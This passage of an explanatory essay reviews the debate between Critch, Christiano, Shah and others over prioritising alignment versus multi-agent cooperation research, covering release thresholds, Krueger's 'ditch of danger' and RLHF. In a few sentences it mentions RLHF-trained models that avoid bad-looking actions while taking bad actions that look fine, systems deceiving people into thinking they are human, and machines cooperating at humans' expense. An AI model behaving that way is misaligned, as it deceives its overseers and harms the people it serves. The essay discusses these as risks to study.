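These scores don't always favour multi-agent research over alignment. Interpretability ties for the highest score, although Critch classed it as a single/single topic. He thought its most important use might be to let institutions that rely on AI see enough of each other's systems to cooperate. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets only 2, because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of machines. Even research on getting those machines to cooperate could help them cooperate at the expense of humans.

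Preference learning and robustness score lowest. Critch expected companies to use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads.

### What decides when a company releases a system

The argument about deployment assumes that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. On that assumption, better research changes when a system is released but not how reliable it is at release. Christiano thought it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed, and release a system when the total is high enough.

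Suppose, for example, that a system gains one point of reliability and one point of speed each year, and that extra alignment research would double the yearly gain in reliability.

| When the company releases the system | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 5 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 2.5, reliability 5 |
| When reliability and speed add up to 10 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3.3, reliability 6.7 |
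| In year 5, because a rival will release then | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 5, reliability 10 |

If reliability alone determines the release date, society loses two and a half years of preparation to the research, and the released system is no safer. If reliability and speed both count, the system is safer but arrives 20 months earlier, so society still loses preparation time under Christiano's model. If competition fixes the date, the research makes the system safer without reducing preparation time. Critch accepted this in 2021, when he wrote that better alignment on any given release date is good.

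Critch told Christiano that reliability mattered so much to companies that it was roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. Christiano later pointed out that this didn't fit the production web story, in which companies adopt less reliably aligned systems because they are more capable. Critch replied that he meant reliability above a threshold, and that he expected companies to set the threshold low.

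This makes the two positions consistent, but it weakens the case against alignment research. If companies stop at a threshold that is too low for humanity's safety, they won't pay for the remaining research needed to make a system safe. Someone else would have to do it and make the result cheap enough for companies to adopt. Critch and Christiano left release dates an open question, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what people know about companies' plans.

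David Krueger, Critch's coauthor on ARCHES, gave a related argument in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies have a huge incentive to deploy it at that stage. Krueger called this stage the "ditch of danger". He imagined a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. If a million such systems ran independently, the chance that humanity survived them all would be about 37%.

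Krueger argues that partial progress on alignment is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that researchers should stop. If companies are already deploying systems they can't trust, stopping would leave that danger in place, and further alignment research might be part of the solution. He wanted more technical work that supports governance, and thought society might have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time.

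### Companies that try and fail

Christiano also used the production web story to question whether companies would solve alignment by themselves, because the companies in it try to make their systems do what they want and fail. He took Critch to be saying that companies would try so hard to solve alignment that a few more researchers wouldn't change their chances of success much.

He gave several reasons to disagree. Few people were working on these problems in 2021, so adding a few more would be a large proportional increase. Research fields are hard to expand quickly, so even if companies invest heavily later, people who start early can have a large influence on what follows. AI might also progress too fast for anyone to solve the problems in time. And satisfied customers might not push companies to fix misaligned systems.

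Critch said this wasn't quite his view. He thought another researcher like Christiano would do more good by studying settings with many agents and stakeholders, because those settings will affect what people want their AI systems to do. He wasn't asking Christiano to quit, and he didn't want to convert existing alignment researchers unless the other work naturally interested them. He said he would send new researchers to alignment instead if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

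That condition tests whether companies make an effort, but Christiano worried that the effort would fail. A company can spend a great deal on alignment and still release a system that isn't aligned, so both of them could be right about what companies do.

### Whether computer science can improve institutions

Christiano agreed that better institutions would be very valuable, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to improve them. He expected that work on how existing people and institutions coordinate would generally be worth more than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating technical research that helps existing institutions coordinate. Critch gave the example of blockchain technology, which he thought had already changed how people cooperate, though he didn't expect it to save the world.

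Another commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technical research was holding back oversight. Such companies already have to document how they develop and test their products, and regulators can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could require the same of AI companies without waiting for advances in interpretability or accountability. This is a good objection to Critch's argument about governance demands for record-keeping and audits, but it applies less well to demands that nobody yet knows how to meet, such as proof that a system won't help cause human extinction.

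Shah used Critch's own theory of how research helps to defend research close to preference learning. He said most governance demands will be for some loosely described property, such as fairness. To meet one, engineers have to work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in unfamiliar situations. He expected this approach to work within a decade for demands like ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. If he's right, robustness and some of the research that Critch classed as preference learning deserve more than 1 out of 10 under Critch's theory.

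Shulman expected smart aligned systems to do much of the technical work on cooperation. Critch had already called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI, because people who hadn't studied them would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. Shulman's suggestion works best for questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a bargaining procedure rewards lying. It works less well for deciding how much weight each person's interests should get, since an answer can be wrong without failing any test.

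### The next researcher

The priority claim depends on how much danger an area accounts for and how much of it one more person could remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment problems make up 60% of the danger from AI and coordination problems 40%, and that 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on coordination. If an extra person's value is the area's share of the danger divided by the number of people already working on it, the next researcher is worth 60/1,000 = 0.06 in alignment and 40/100 = 0.4 in coordination. So someone can think alignment accounts for most of the danger and still want the next researcher to work on coordination.

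If technical research can help with only a tenth of the coordination problems, because the rest need lawyers and politicians, the figure for coordination falls to 4/100 = 0.04, below the figure for alignment. Christiano doubts Critch's recommendations for roughly this reason. Critch would also subtract the harm of earlier deployment from the value of alignment research, and the result could be negative.

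Shah guessed in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021 that, all else equal, intent alignment was the more impactful choice "on the current margin, for technical research in particular". But he thought this mattered less, for any given person, than which topic interested them more. Critch emphatically agreed with that last point. He said he was trying to change a situation in which almost everyone concerned about existential risk worked on alignment and almost no one worked on cooperation. Shah replied that Critch had convinced him it wasn't very important to work out which was better on the margin.

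Christiano objected that Critch's earlier statements had been stronger. Critch had written against adding new researchers to the effort to make alignment cheaper or easier, and Christiano thought this was pretty similar to telling people not to work on it. Christiano didn't claim that alignment was the most important thing to work on, but he thought working on it was among the best ways to address misaligned AI. Critch said he was claiming neither that "cooperation is all you need" nor that "alignment is all you need". He thought the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, which people could solve only by being good at both cooperation and alignment.

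Shah also thought he and Critch might agree about commercial incentives. He had estimated that, without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future, the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment was 10%. His main reason for not putting it higher was the strength of those incentives. If so, he said, they mainly disagreed about whether governance would be good enough by default, and he was much more optimistic about that than Critch. Christiano was less willing to rely on commercial incentives. So although they agree that alignment isn't enough, they disagree about more than priorities, because each man's priorities depend partly on how much danger he expects to remain.

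### Have companies delivered alignment?

Critch's forecast for preference learning soon began to come true. By 2023 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the main way companies adjusted their language models before release. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano had helped develop the method at OpenAI.

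People also used RLHF as a test case when arguing about whether alignment work speeds up deployment. One critic said that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that the public could easily use. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. They disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF, which we can't determine from ChatGPT's success alone.

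The popularity of RLHF doesn't mean that companies have solved alignment. Christiano himself warned that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment. He expected harder problems where people can't easily judge a system's answers, or where a rare failure could be disastrous.

The spread of RLHF fits Critch's expectation that companies would keep trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but it doesn't show that trying is enough. Christiano accepted that RLHF can produce models that avoid actions that look bad but still take bad actions that look fine. Such a model could still meet Critch's low threshold for release.

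How much another researcher could add depends on why the harder problems remain unsolved. One more person could be very valuable if too few people have worked on them, but may achieve little if no current approach works on them.

### Has multi-agent research stayed neglected?

Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers concerned about existential risk would neglect many-to-many delegation for at least another three to five years. The subject has attracted attention since then. Hammond and colleagues published their long report on multi-agent risks in 2025, and by 2026 a British government agency was planning a research programme on AI agents that negotiate for people. Großmann collected experiments by several teams on how groups of agents go wrong.

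To tell whether the field is still neglected, we would need to compare its number of researchers, or the money spent on it, with the figures for alignment in both 2021 and 2026. A list of publications isn't enough, because alignment research has grown as well. The comparison would also have to distinguish between research on protecting people and research on making groups of agents more productive. Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to no longer be neglected at all by 2030, and still thought it would do little for existential safety. Only growth in areas like accountability and social choice, which he expected to remain moderately neglected, would weaken his case for sending people there.

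Even with an exact count, we would have to see what companies do after an advance in alignment to know how alignment research affects release dates. If they released systems earlier with the same rate of serious failures, that would support Critch's model, and if the failure rate fell, that would support Christiano's. The comparison is difficult because each new generation of AI can also do more. A system that fails half as often as its predecessor may still be more dangerous if people trust it with more important decisions.
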